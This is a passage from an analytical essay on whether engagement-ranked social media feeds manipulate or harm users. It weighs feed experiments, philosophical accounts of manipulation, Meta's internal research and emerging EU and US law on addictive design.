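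Changing a feed can affect what people know without affecting polarization. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions change, reports that removing reshared posts on Facebook didn't reduce polarization. But it did leave people knowing less about politics, according to an article in *Science* quoted in Reason's *Our News Feeds Ourselves* (2023). People had evidently learned things they had reason to know from some reshared posts. Adding reliable news to people's feeds in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge had no significant effect on news knowledge.

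**Well-being.** Switching X's algorithm on or off did not change people's life satisfaction, and the alternative rankings had no measurable effect on well-being in six months. The alternative rankings did make people's reported experiences on the platforms slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly in the groups that saw added news or posts challenging political stereotypes. Those rankings may have displaced posts that people valued. The field experiment in *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* did find harm to well-being, but it studied Facebook as a whole. Lost time and notifications could matter as much as the ranking.

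### What a null result rules out

A null result means that researchers didn't find a difference large enough to distinguish from chance. How much that tells us depends partly on the size of the study. Piccardi and colleagues' estimate of 2.1 degrees had a margin of error running from 0.15 to 4.06. With half as many participants and the same estimate, the range would have been about −0.7 to 4.9, which includes zero, so the result would have been null.

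Nyhan and colleagues had a much larger sample and estimated the effects precisely. They found no effect on eight measures they had chosen in advance, including affective polarization and belief in false claims. This is good evidence that showing people a third less content from their own side for a few months around an election does not make them noticeably less hostile or less extreme. Anyone who blames American polarization on echo chambers in Facebook's feed should take this evidence seriously.

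It is weaker evidence about the feed as a whole, for several reasons.

Switching off an algorithm doesn't undo the choices it has led people to make, so an experiment that does this may find no effect even if the algorithm had already changed its users. On X, people who had the algorithm switched on began to follow more conservative activists, and people who had it switched off kept following the accounts they already followed. By the end of the study, the chronological feeds of people who had been switched to the algorithm contained 60 percent more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had stayed on the chronological feed, although the researchers could check this only for the few hundred people who recorded their feeds. This may be why Guess and colleagues found no effect on attitudes, since they also switched off an algorithm that people had long been using.

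Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news, and they may also have differed in ways nobody measured, such as how much they like to be in control. Adjusting for the measured differences didn't remove the contrast between switching on and switching off. Ruling out unmeasured differences would require assigning people to a feed when they first join a platform.

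The exposure may have been too short. Piccardi and colleagues changed feeds for only a week, and simulated users can drift over a long series of recommendations. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that people take about three months to adjust to a change in ranking, and argue that their six-month study probably captured the full effect on individuals. If adjustment takes about three months, the three-month studies on Facebook and Instagram were barely long enough.

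A small average effect can also hide a large effect on a vulnerable group. Suppose a feed shifts one user in 100 by a full standard deviation and leaves the others alone. The average shift is 0.01 standard deviations, less than half the smallest shift the Prosocial Ranking Challenge could detect with more than 9,000 people. On a platform with 100 million users, a million people would have changed considerably. Opposite effects can also cancel out in measures of average opinion, for example if a feed moves left-wing users to the left and right-wing users to the right, though this should show up in measures of polarization. On X, the shift in opinions seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved, but the sample was too small to test such differences reliably. Piccardi and colleagues looked for differences between groups, including the two parties, and found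 none.

Most important, these experiments change the feeds of a few people while everyone else's stay the same. Milli and colleagues point out that the Facebook and Instagram experiment therefore leaves out how ranking changes what people post. Suppose engagement ranking has led politicians to write harsher posts, which make every reader three degrees colder toward the other party, whichever feed they use. Suppose ranking also makes its own users one degree colder by putting the harshest posts first. An experiment that compares the two feeds will find a difference of one degree, although ranking has made its users four degrees colder.

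Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would reduce polarization more if whole platforms adopted them, because creators would adapt and because the rankings would reach phones, where most people use social media and where the extension couldn't change feeds. This is reasonable, but their experiment couldn't test it. Platform-wide adoption could also make an alternative ranking work less well. If a whole platform went chronological, for example, accounts would have more reason to post all day, and an experiment on individual users wouldn't capture the result.

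Finally, the control group's feed may not have been the usual one. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues objected that Facebook had made temporary emergency changes to its ranking around the 2020 election to limit false claims of voter fraud. As a result, the chronological-feed experiment compared chronological order with a version of Facebook's algorithm that showed less misinformation than usual. The objection applies most directly to the finding that chronological feeds contained more untrustworthy content, but it also makes the null result on attitudes harder to apply to Facebook's usual algorithm. Running a study independently of the company doesn't fully solve this problem because, as Gauthier and colleagues note, a platform can change its algorithm during any study without telling the researchers.

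### Which charges need effects

On Klenk's view, whether a feed's influence is manipulative depends on how the feed picks posts. The evidence for the charge is the scoring formula, the company's aims and what happens to the feed when engineers change the objective. Even if all of these experiments had found no effect on opinions, the charge would be just as strong. On the views of Barnhill, Wood, and Pepp and her coauthors, the charge needs evidence of how posts affect people as they read them. The surveys inside the feed come closest to providing this, and they would come closer if they also asked whether people endorsed their reactions.

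Large effects don't establish manipulation either. In 2020, Guess and colleagues found more political and more untrustworthy content in chronological feeds on both platforms. If this content misinformed some users, the feed harmed them, but sorting posts by time didn't manipulate them. X's algorithm changed opinions, but one would need to know how it changed them before calling them manipulated. A user who was convinced by a conservative's argument changed her mind for a reason, while one worn down by seeing the same insult every day probably didn't.

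Graff's charge that a feed wrongfully puts people's autonomy at risk needs some evidence about effects, because a risk has to be predictable, but it doesn't need proof that a particular user has suffered. To show that a feed has harmed people, a critic has to prove that they are worse off than they would have been with some other feed, and say which one. Twitter's engagement ranking did worse than a chronological list in the audit of its political tweets, but Facebook's might do better than one if the measure were misinformation.

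A claim for compensation needs the most evidence, because it concerns one person. If a feed harms one user in 100, an experiment with 10,000 people might show that about 100 are worse off without showing which ones. A woman who says her feed made her sleep badly for a year would still have to show, under the court's rules, that the feed harmed her.

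## What changes when a company knows that its feed harms people?

Even if the woman who slept badly proves that her feed was the cause, the company can reply that it did not know. Whether this helps the company depends on what she accuses it of. Philosophers writing about manipulation have used words such as "careless", "negligent" and "reckless" rather loosely, but lawyers give some of them fairly exact meanings.

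### Four states of mind

Many American states have based their criminal law on the Model Penal Code, a model statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962. The code defines four states of mind, and the institute's blog, The ALI Adviser, reprints the definitions. Suppose four companies send teenagers notifications at midnight, and some sleep badly as a result.

| State of mind | Definition, shortened | Midnight notifications |
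|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Should be aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, but isn't | The company never asks what the notifications do to sleep, though any careful company would |
| Recklessness | Is aware of such a risk and disregards it | Its researchers warn that sleep may well suffer, and it carries on |
| Knowledge | Is practically certain that the harm will result | Its tests show that the notifications cost teenagers sleep, and it carries on |
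| Purpose | Aims to cause the harm | It wants teenagers to be tired because tired people scroll more |

Purpose is the most blameworthy of the Model Penal Code's four levels of culpability and negligence the least, according to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*. Tort law, which decides when people owe compensation, usually requires less culpability than criminal law. Ordinary negligence in tort means failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm, whatever one was thinking, so a company that knows about a harm can also be negligent.

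The code applies these terms separately to each part of an offense, and a company can likewise have different states of mind about different things. It may send the notifications for the purpose of bringing teenagers back but be only reckless about harming their sleep.

Klenk's indifference is none of the four. It resembles recklessness, but a reckless person disregards a risk of harm, while Klenk's manipulator disregards whether the means of influence reveal reasons. All four companies are indifferent in this sense if they send the notifications simply because these bring people back, and so is a fifth company that does the same without harming anybody. A doctor who tells a patient that he has cancer is practically certain to distress him, but she isn't indifferent, because she tells him so that he can decide what to do. Since Klenk now defines manipulation by function, an indifferent system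 needn't have any state of mind.

### What the companies knew

Sean Parker's remarks of November 2017 show why it matters exactly what someone knew. In Axios' *Sean Parker unloads on Facebook*, he says that the founders of social networks were "exploiting a vulnerability in human psychology", "understood this consciously" and did it anyway. But he also doubts that he really understood the consequences, and says that "God only knows" what the product is doing to children's brains. He admits to deliberately capturing attention by means he knew were exploitative, but not to knowing of any harm. He left the presidency in 2005, before Facebook had a News Feed, so his remarks are weak evidence about ranking.

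Better evidence comes from inside the company, which renamed itself Meta in 2021. Much of it appears in *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief by school districts that are suing Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google, the owner of YouTube. The districts' lawyers chose the quotations from Meta's documents, which weren't public at the time.

In 2018, Meta surveyed 20,000 American Facebook users and matched their answers with a month of data on their behavior. It estimated that 3.1 percent had severe "problematic use" and 55 percent a mild form, and the researchers sent the results to Mark Zuckerberg. According to the brief, Meta publicly called 3.1 percent an upper bound. A 2019 survey of 42,000 people in several countries put the figure at 12.5 percent. It counted people who very often lacked control over their use or felt guilty about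 it, and who also reported damage to their sleep, parenting, relationships or productivity. The higher figure doesn't show that the problem had grown, because the questions and countries had changed. But Zuckerberg acknowledged in his deposition that even the lower figure meant millions of people.

Hagey and Horwitz reported on documents that a whistleblower disclosed in 2021 about Facebook's ranking change of January 2018, which gave emoji reactions and comments far more weight than likes. By April 2019, the company had heard complaints from political parties that the change rewarded attacks. In a comment that the brief quotes, an employee objected that Facebook counted the anger emoji as four times as important as a like, even though Zuckerberg had suggested using it to express dislike. Another employee wrote that the company tuned the algorithm for engagement in a "principle-less way",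 which comes close to what Klenk means by indifference.

The brief also says that Meta allowed a ranking change to worsen a safety measure by up to 0.24 percent for teenagers, but by only 0.1 percent for users in general. Meta's own expert witness called it "intuitively plausible" that this protected teenagers less than it should. The limit for teenagers might be looser because measurements on a smaller group are noisier, but a company that sets such a limit is aware of the risk.

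The best-known disclosure is a 2019 slide that read "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls", quoted in the *Wall Street Journal* by Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman (2021) in *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show*. Newton (2021) replied for Instagram the same day in *Using research to improve your experience*, writing that the story relied on "a limited set of findings". Raychoudhury (2021), Facebook's head of research, gave a fuller reply in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, explaining that the one in three referred only to girls who already had body image issues. Of these, 22 percent said Instagram made things better and 45.5 percent said it made no difference. On the other eleven issues, such as loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who struggled with them said Instagram helped than hurt. Raychoudhury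 added that some of the research relied on only 40 teenagers and that none of it measured cause and effect.

Michigan Public (2021) adds that the body image figure came from about 150 respondents, and quotes the researcher Candice Odgers describing the wider literature on media and children as "mostly null". Facebook was right that the figure did not mean one in three of all girls felt worse, and that teenagers can be mistaken about why they feel bad. But among girls with body image issues, those who felt worse outnumbered those who felt better by about three to two, which is a worrying sign worth following up. Most of these findings concern Instagram as a whole, but the one most relevant to ranking is a March 2020 warning that the Explore page, which an algorithm fills, can lead people deep into harmful content.

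In late 2019, Meta's researchers designed Project Mercury, an experiment that would randomly ask some people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month. Random assignment meant that the study could test for causation, not just correlation. In pilot tests, people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then ended the project. *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), a Reuters report reprinted in Insurance Journal, quotes Meta's spokesman Andy Stone as saying that the method was flawed. According to Fast Company, Stone said the study had failed to overcome "expectation effects".

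This objection is serious because people know when they have given up Facebook, and those who expect to feel better may say that they do. But Meta could have asked people beforehand what they expected and checked whether that explained the results. Internally, Nick Clegg, then its head of public affairs, questioned whether expectations could explain the whole effect. The pilot also had people give up all of Facebook, so it couldn't show that the feed was to blame.

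An internal TikTok document links compulsive use to "a slew of negative mental effects", but only as a correlation. Insurance Journal notes that the allegations against TikTok, Snap and Google are less detailed than those against Meta.

Stone says the school districts' case relies on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions". There is some reason for caution, since the brief dates the same Instagram memo, which recommended telling users how the product affects their brains, to late 2019 in one passage and to 2017 in others. A researcher's chat remark that Instagram "is a drug" is also much weaker evidence than a survey of 42,000 people. But selective quotation can't easily explain the surveys or Zuckerberg's testimony. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) cites his deposition, where he answered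 "Yes" when asked whether Meta knew that problematic use was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users.

Meta also argued there that social media addiction is not an accepted diagnosis, and that what some employees believed doesn't show what its executives knew when they spoke in public. The judge left these questions for trial. When deciding such a motion, a court reads the evidence in favor of the side opposing it, so the order doesn't establish what anyone at Meta knew.

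### More manipulative or more blameworthy?

Suppose researchers tell a company that its scoring formula makes some teenagers sleep badly, and the next day the company is still running the same formula.

On Klenk's view, the feed seems no more manipulative once the company knows about the harm. It picks the same posts in the same way, and users couldn't tell the difference. But the company can no longer excuse itself by saying it didn't know. Blame can also increase where there is no manipulation. If a company learns that its chronological feed keeps teenagers up at night and does nothing, it is more to blame than before, but sorting posts by time hasn't become manipulative.

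Knowing that some people will be harmed doesn't settle how much blame a company deserves. A carmaker that sells a million cars is practically certain that some buyers will die in them, but few people regard it as a knowing killer. A platform with 100 million users can be equally certain that some of them will be worse off, however it orders their feeds. In such cases the code's definition of recklessness is a better guide, because under it, blame depends on whether the risk was justifiable. That depends on how bad the harm is, what people gain from the feed and what else the company could have done.

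Wells and colleagues report that Facebook's own research found most teenagers could manage the effects of comparing themselves with others. One remedy, hiding the number of likes, did not improve well-being in a test, but executives recommended launching it anyway, partly because it would make the company look good. The brief lists other remedies that it says Meta didn't adopt, such as scoring posts as a set instead of one by one, so that software can take account of ten dieting tips in a row. It also quotes a policy of giving people control "but not in a way that hurts [engagement] metrics". If Meta followed that policy, it ruled out any control that reduced engagement without weighing the harm against the benefits.

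One argument that the feed does become more manipulative relies on definitions that include the influencer's state of mind. Marcia Baron, for instance, describes manipulation as a combination of intent and recklessness. On that definition, a company that always wanted people's attention might start to manipulate them when it learns that its feed harms them and becomes reckless about how it gets their attention.

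The other argument works even on Klenk's view, because new knowledge can change the explanation for a company's ranking formula. In 2018, Facebook could say that it rewarded comments because people comment on what matters to them, especially posts by friends and family. If that was its reason, the extra weight on comments served, at least in part, to show people posts they had reason to see. That explanation becomes less credible once the company has good evidence that many comments come from people provoked into an argument. If it keeps the weight anyway, it more likely does so because comments keep people on the site. The same goes for the anger emoji once the company knows that people use it to express dislike.

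When a company learns that its feed makes people lose sleep, the feed doesn't become more manipulative, because the company hasn't learned whether its signals track people's reasons. I would therefore distinguish learning about harm, which makes a company more blameworthy, from learning that its signals don't show what people have reason to see, which can also make its feed more manipulative.

### Graff's alternative: risks to autonomy

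If only knowledge counted against a company, it could protect itself by not studying its users. Negligence also covers those who should have known, and Graff models his account on it. He holds that influence that predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk is, other things being equal, wrongful if the influencer could refrain from it, whether or not it counts as manipulation. A housing company wrongs its tenants if their building collapses on them because of its neglect, whatever it intended. Someone who exposes people to asbestos wrongs them even if nobody can tell whether it caused a particular cancer.

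Graff names two conditions for being autonomous. First, a person must be able, often enough, to act for reasons that really count in favor of what she does. False news stories and advertisements that play on irrational fears interfere with this. Second, her decisions must fit her commitments and life plans. Both conditions come in degrees. A feed can interfere with a single choice or wear down the abilities that autonomy depends on, such as telling truth from falsehood or having enough self-esteem to stick to a plan.

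The Sharely example shows why Graff needs the second condition. Suppose Alice had already decided to spend her evenings learning French when the party photos made her insecure and the concert advertisement appeared. She has a reason to go to the concert, since she vaguely likes the band. Sharely could tell her that her activity suggests an interest in livelier evenings, and she might agree on reflection. Her choice would then respond to a reason, but not to her plans. One concert hardly matters, but if this happens most evenings, she won't learn French and may eventually stop thinking of herself as curious about languages.

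Even without causing Alice's insecurity, Sharely could detect it and time the advertisement accordingly. According to a Facebook document leaked in 2017, which Graff cites, the company could tell from teenagers' activity when they felt "stressed" or "useless". Facebook denied using this to target advertisements.

Graff's account has several advantages over the indifference view. It doesn't condemn the video about the dripping tap or an app full of funny dog videos, unless they put someone's autonomy at risk. It can also provide grounds to object to influence that Klenk's view permits. An honest events app that chose its notices to show Alice good reasons to go out would pass Klenk's test, but sending them every evening could still crowd out her French.

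The internal documents are also more useful on Graff's account. Instagram's researchers found that teenagers often knew the app was bad for them but felt unable to stop, which is close to a failure of his first condition. The surveys of problematic use are therefore more relevant to his charge than the body image findings, which bear on autonomy mainly through self-esteem. Meta's reply that its research showed only correlations is also weaker against Graff, because he requires a predictable risk, not proof that a particular person was harmed. The reply still has some force, since the correlations may arise because unhappy teenagers use Instagram more. If the company could have predicted the risk before its researchers reported it, then by his standard it was already in the wrong.

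Graff's account also has weaknesses. It largely leaves out attempts that put nobody at risk. If a company tried to exploit insecure teenagers with software too crude to influence anyone, Klenk could still call the attempt manipulative, but Graff's conditions wouldn't apply. Graff also needs a baseline for how people act without such influence, and Nys and Engelen (2022), whom he quotes, object that people often fail to act rationally even then. He replies that autonomy comes in degrees and that algorithms target individual weaknesses in ways everyday life doesn't.

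That reply is an empirical claim, and Graff's examples are meant to illustrate it, not prove it. Researchers have measured how much asbestos raises the risk of cancer, but the large feed experiments mostly measured opinions, emotions and time spent, so they don't show how often people like Alice give up their plans. Graff also doesn't say how large a risk has to be before it is wrongful. He doubts that anyone can state exact criteria, and instead offers warning signs that should prompt a closer look, such as a model that detects users' moods precisely and exploits them whenever that raises engagement.

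## How does the law treat engagement-optimized feeds?

Few laws require anyone to prove that a feed manipulates people. A European regulator may only have to show that a company assessed a risk carelessly, while an American suing over her own injuries must show that the design harmed her. Some laws cover how feeds rank content, but others cover only interface features. The European Union has the broadest rules in force. In the United States, most legal change has come from juries, state legislatures and arguments about free speech.

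### The Digital Services Act

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) bans online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. A regulator doesn't have to prove intent, because the act's preamble covers designs that impair people's choices "either on purpose or in effect".

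Article 25 of the DSA doesn't define manipulation, and it is unclear whether the article covers ranking. The act counts any software as an interface, which would include a ranking model. But the preamble's examples include misleading buttons and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, and other articles deal with recommender systems. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that article 25 excludes practices that EU consumer law or data protection law already covers. The European Commission issued its first fine under the DSA in December 2025, against X, according to Computer Weekly's *TikTok's addictive design breaches EU law* (2026). Part of that case concerned X's blue check marks, which the Commission considered deceptive, and none of it concerned the feed.

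Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems and explain why some count for more than others. A company can comply by announcing that it ranks posts by predicted comments and viewing time. On Klenk's view, such a notice does not change whether the feed is manipulative, just as X's publication of its weights did not.

Article 38 applies only to very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning the automated analysis of personal data to predict someone's interests or behavior. Compliance depends only on the system's design. The alternative doesn't have to be chronological and can still select posts for the reactions they draw. For example, a page that showed everyone the most-commented posts first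 would qualify.

Articles 34 and 35 constrain ranking the most. They require very large platforms to assess "systemic risks", including serious harm to users' mental well-being, and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. The assessment has to consider the design of the recommender system. The Commission has to prove only that the company's assessment or measures fell short, not that the company meant harm or that the feed made a particular person ill. This resembles Graff's view that a company wrongs people when it predictably endangers their autonomy and could avoid doing so. An app that ranks funny dog videos by predicted laughter would probably pass, even if it ignores people's reasons.

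### The findings on TikTok and Meta

The Commission has issued three preliminary findings about addictive or harmful design under these articles in 2026, and none was final in early December. According to the Commission's first announcement, reprinted by IT-Online, a company under investigation may inspect the Commission's files and reply in writing. The Commission consults a board of national regulators before it decides. A fine can reach 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would make its maximum fine about $11 billion.

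The first finding, issued on 6 February, concerned TikTok's addictive design. SCL's *European Commission says TikTok's addictive design breaches DSA* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalized recommender system among the features at issue. The Commission argued that some features "reward" users with new content, which increases the urge to keep scrolling and may lead to compulsive behavior. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the investigators used TikTok's risk reports and internal data, published research and interviews with experts. TikTok had already introduced screen-time limits, but the Commission evidently considered them insufficient. In *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, Stokel-Walker (2026) quotes a TikTok spokesperson who called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless"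 and said the company would challenge them by every available means.

On 10 July the Commission reached a similar finding about Facebook and Instagram. Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026) reports that the Commission objected to infinite scroll and autoplay and found that Meta had not done enough about the risks to the mental health of users, including children. Meta has argued in the American litigation that social media addiction is not an accepted diagnosis. That argument would help it less here, because a design can put mental health at risk without causing a recognized addiction.

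The third finding, of 6 November, concerns the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's For You feed and is the most relevant to ranking. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* objects that the more someone interacts with one kind of video, the more of it the feed recommends, even if the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the press release's claim that the system treats such interactions as "positive signs of interest". TikTok disputes the findings.

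Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that, according to officials, EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender. One official said the investigation was "addressing a business model". The February finding had also mentioned the recommender, but as one of several addictive features. Holt (2026) reports in *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules* that the Commission wants TikTok to change how the page works.

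Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examined TikTok's own risk report for 2025, which uses the term "Concentrated Content" for repeated videos on one theme that are harmless individually but may hurt people in quantity. TikTok did not rate rabbit holes separately, but included them in a broad category of risks, along with dangerous challenges, that it rated medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them.

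TikTok's main safeguard is a set of models that spread similar videos out, but Isola found that the report doesn't state how much repetition they allow. For example, a rule against showing two dieting videos in a row would still let every second video be about dieting. TikTok cited the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules as evidence that its safeguards worked. But the models that spread videos out deal with videos that break no rules, so the removals don't show whether people still get repeated videos on the same theme. TikTok also measured its tools for users by how many people used them, which doesn't show whether the tools helped.

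Philosophers who care about reasons should particularly welcome the Commission's point about signs of interest. A girl may watch dieting videos to the end because they frighten her, and watch time can't distinguish fear from interest. If the finding stands, a company will have to consider what its signals mean, at least when a mistake could damage people's health. When the stakes are lower, it can keep treating long viewing as a sign of interest.

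### The AI Act's narrower ban

The EU's AI Act bans manipulation more explicitly than the DSA, and it can apply to feed ranking because a recommender system that learns from data will usually count as an AI system. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* points to article 5(1)(a), which covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and article 5(1)(b), which covers exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both have applied since February 2025.

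To enforce the first ban, a regulator has to establish four things:

1. The system uses a technique of one of these kinds.
2. The technique aims to distort people's behavior materially by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, or has that effect.
3. It leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

In the earlier example, an invented provocation drew comments from six users in 100, two of whom would have commented even on reflection. The other four users' comments may satisfy the third condition, but a rash comment hardly ever does significant harm. Notifications that keep teenagers awake night after night come closer to doing so. Even then, "purposefully" does not easily describe a trick that a model learned by itself, although the second condition covers effects that nobody wanted.

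*Beyond possessive agency*, a critique of EU and British law, argues that these laws treat agency as something each individual possesses, when recommender systems blur the line between what users do and what platforms do to them. The third condition illustrates this problem. If a feed has changed someone's tastes over two years, there may be no clear answer to what she would otherwise have decided. A regulator can still compare her with similar people who used a different feed, so I don't think the condition is useless, but it is hard to prove.

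### Two proposals on addictive design

Minors already have more protection than adults. Article 28 of the DSA requires platforms that minors can use to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security, and in July 2025 the Commission published non-binding guidelines on how to do so. According to Osborne Clarke's summary, the guidelines advise platforms to rely more on what children explicitly say they want than on how they behave, and to remove persuasive features "aimed predominantly at engagement".

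The Commission has since proposed two laws. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that these are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The Commission presented the EU KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. According to its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, the name stands for "Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy".

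Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, explains that article 9 would bar social media and video platforms from using designs "intended or likely" to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors. Its examples include autoplay, endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications that pull minors back and rewards for posting. Either intent or likelihood would be enough, so a regulator could use a company's plans to show the first or research on other teenagers to show the second, without finding a particular child who had been harmed. The design rules would protect every user the company hasn't established to be over 18.

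The proposal also addresses ranking. According to Dreyer's German overview, *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, the ban on accounts for under-15s covers services with any one of several risky features, including a recommender system that relies on profiling and recommendations from outside a user's own subscriptions. Parents could open restricted accounts for children of 13 and 14, with at most an hour's use a day. Dreyer expects the ban to cover every large platform, because each has at least one of the features. However, profiling is a poor test of whether a system ignores users' reasons, because a video site that studied each child's progress to pick the most useful chess lesson would also meet the criterion.

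The second proposal, the Digital Fairness Act, followed on 11 November. The European Commission's stated reason for it is that existing consumer rules predate the attention economy (*Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Unlike the DSA, it would cover every trader, including streaming services such as Netflix that don't host users' posts. Article 10 would ban interfaces "likely to deceive or manipulate" consumers, or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behavior. It would also refer to a list of banned tricks, such as fake notifications.

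Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal counts continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". They describe this as clarifying how people already interpret the law. The definition could matter a great deal for feeds, because it means a company can distort a consumer's economic behavior by keeping her watching, even if she never buys anything.

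For addictive features, however, the proposal mostly requires an off switch. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, writes in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that article 17 covers features such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and engagement streaks. The Commission considered turning attention-maximizing features off by default for everybody, but rejected the idea partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Yet of the respondents to its consultation who supported EU action, 58 percent wanted such features off until people chose them. Domínguez de Olazábal fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made refusal tedious and people then blamed the law.

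The fear seems justified. Nearly all participants in the Netflix experiment usually watched on television, where they couldn't turn autoplay off. The proposal would require accessible and effective controls, which should prevent this problem, but many people never change a default. The legal effect of the switch is also unclear. Domínguez de Olazábal asks whether a feature could be unlawful manipulation under article 10 even if users can turn it off under article 17, and wants the text to rule out the switch as a defense.

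Industry critics think the proposal goes too far. The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* reports that Apple, Google and TikTok told the Commission that existing law already deals with these harms. This is partly true of TikTok's feed, as the findings of February and November show, but less true of services outside the DSA. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, objects to the category of addictive design itself. Its European tech head, Patrick Grady, says that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction. He adds that if a feature is addictive because it leads to "compulsive" or "excessive" use, books and television might be addictive too.

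Grady is right that a gripping novel can keep someone up all night. Klenk's definition doesn't answer this point, because a novelist who ends every chapter on a cliffhanger may also be choosing the means for its effect. A better reply is that a company can watch millions of people, find out what makes them stay longer than they meant to, and adjust the product to make that happen more often. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) make a version of this argument in *Digital Fairness Act*, tracing manipulative and addictive design to engagement-driven business models and to how much more companies know than their users. But this reply gives regulators a reason to examine how a company tests its features, while the proposal lists features.

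In Graff's example, the fictional network Sharely shows Alice a concert advertisement when she feels insecure. The Digital Fairness Act would also do little for her. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission's preferred option had included a general ban on personalized advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. The proposed article 12 bans profiling-based advertisements only if the trader knows that the consumer is a minor or uses sensitive data, such as health data. Another article would recognize circumstances that make an adult vulnerable, but only if they are grave enough to impair her judgment, and a lonely evening probably wouldn't qualify.

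Neither proposal is law. Parliament and the member states still have to agree, and the Digital Fairness Act would apply only 12 months after it enters into force. Parliament has seemed willing to go further, at least for minors. The European Parliament's *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs* reports that members called for a ban on the most harmful addictive practices and for switching off the others by default.

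### American juries

In the United States, people who say a platform injured them have mostly sued under ordinary negligence law. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in how they designed and ran their platforms and in failing to warn users of the dangers. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, said she had used both compulsively since childhood and that this had damaged her mental health. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation, 70 percent of it from Meta, and another $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled.

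She had to prove that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her own illness, which is the most demanding kind of effect to prove. She didn't have to prove that they wanted to harm her, though punitive damages in California require malice, oppression or fraud. The judge told jurors not to hold the companies responsible for what other people had posted, so the case depended on features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. Meta and Google both disputed the verdict, and appeals can reduce or overturn such awards. The trial was a test case for a large group of similar lawsuits, but its verdict doesn't bind other courts.

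A day earlier, a jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties for breaking the state's consumer protection law. The state accused Meta of misleading the public about how safe its platforms were for children and of exposing children to sexual exploitation. Meta said it would appeal. Such a case depends largely on what the company knew and what it told people. A company could avoid the charge of misleading the public by describing its feed honestly, without changing how it picks posts.

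School districts have brought federal cases in Northern California, arguing that the platforms harmed their pupils and left schools to pay for the consequences. In November 2023, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge overseeing the federal litigation, ruled that federal law barred product-defect claims about algorithms that promote addictive engagement and about feeds with no beginning or end. She let claims about missing parental controls and poor tools for limiting one's own time go ahead. In 2026 the court refused Meta's request to dispose of claims against it before trial, so Meta still had to answer evidence about what it knew.

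### Section 230 and recommendations

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 barred those claims. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If a user posts something defamatory on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but generally not Facebook. Platforms argue that choosing and ordering posts is part of publishing them, and most federal appeals courts that have considered recommendations have agreed.

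In August 2024 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and neighboring states, disagreed in *Anderson v. TikTok*. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson had died after trying the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. TikTok's For You feed had recommended a video of it to her. The court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, so section 230 did not protect the company from a lawsuit over it. It suggested that the result might have been different if she had found the video by searching.

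The decision treats a feed's influence as separate from that of the person who made the video, as the case of Marianne and the radicals suggested one should. It doesn't make a recommendation unlawful, and the family still had to prove its claims, including what TikTok knew about the danger and whether the feed caused the death. The Fourth Circuit took the opposite view of Facebook's algorithm in 2025, so whether such a claim survives depends partly on where someone brings it.

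### Feeds for minors and the First Amendment

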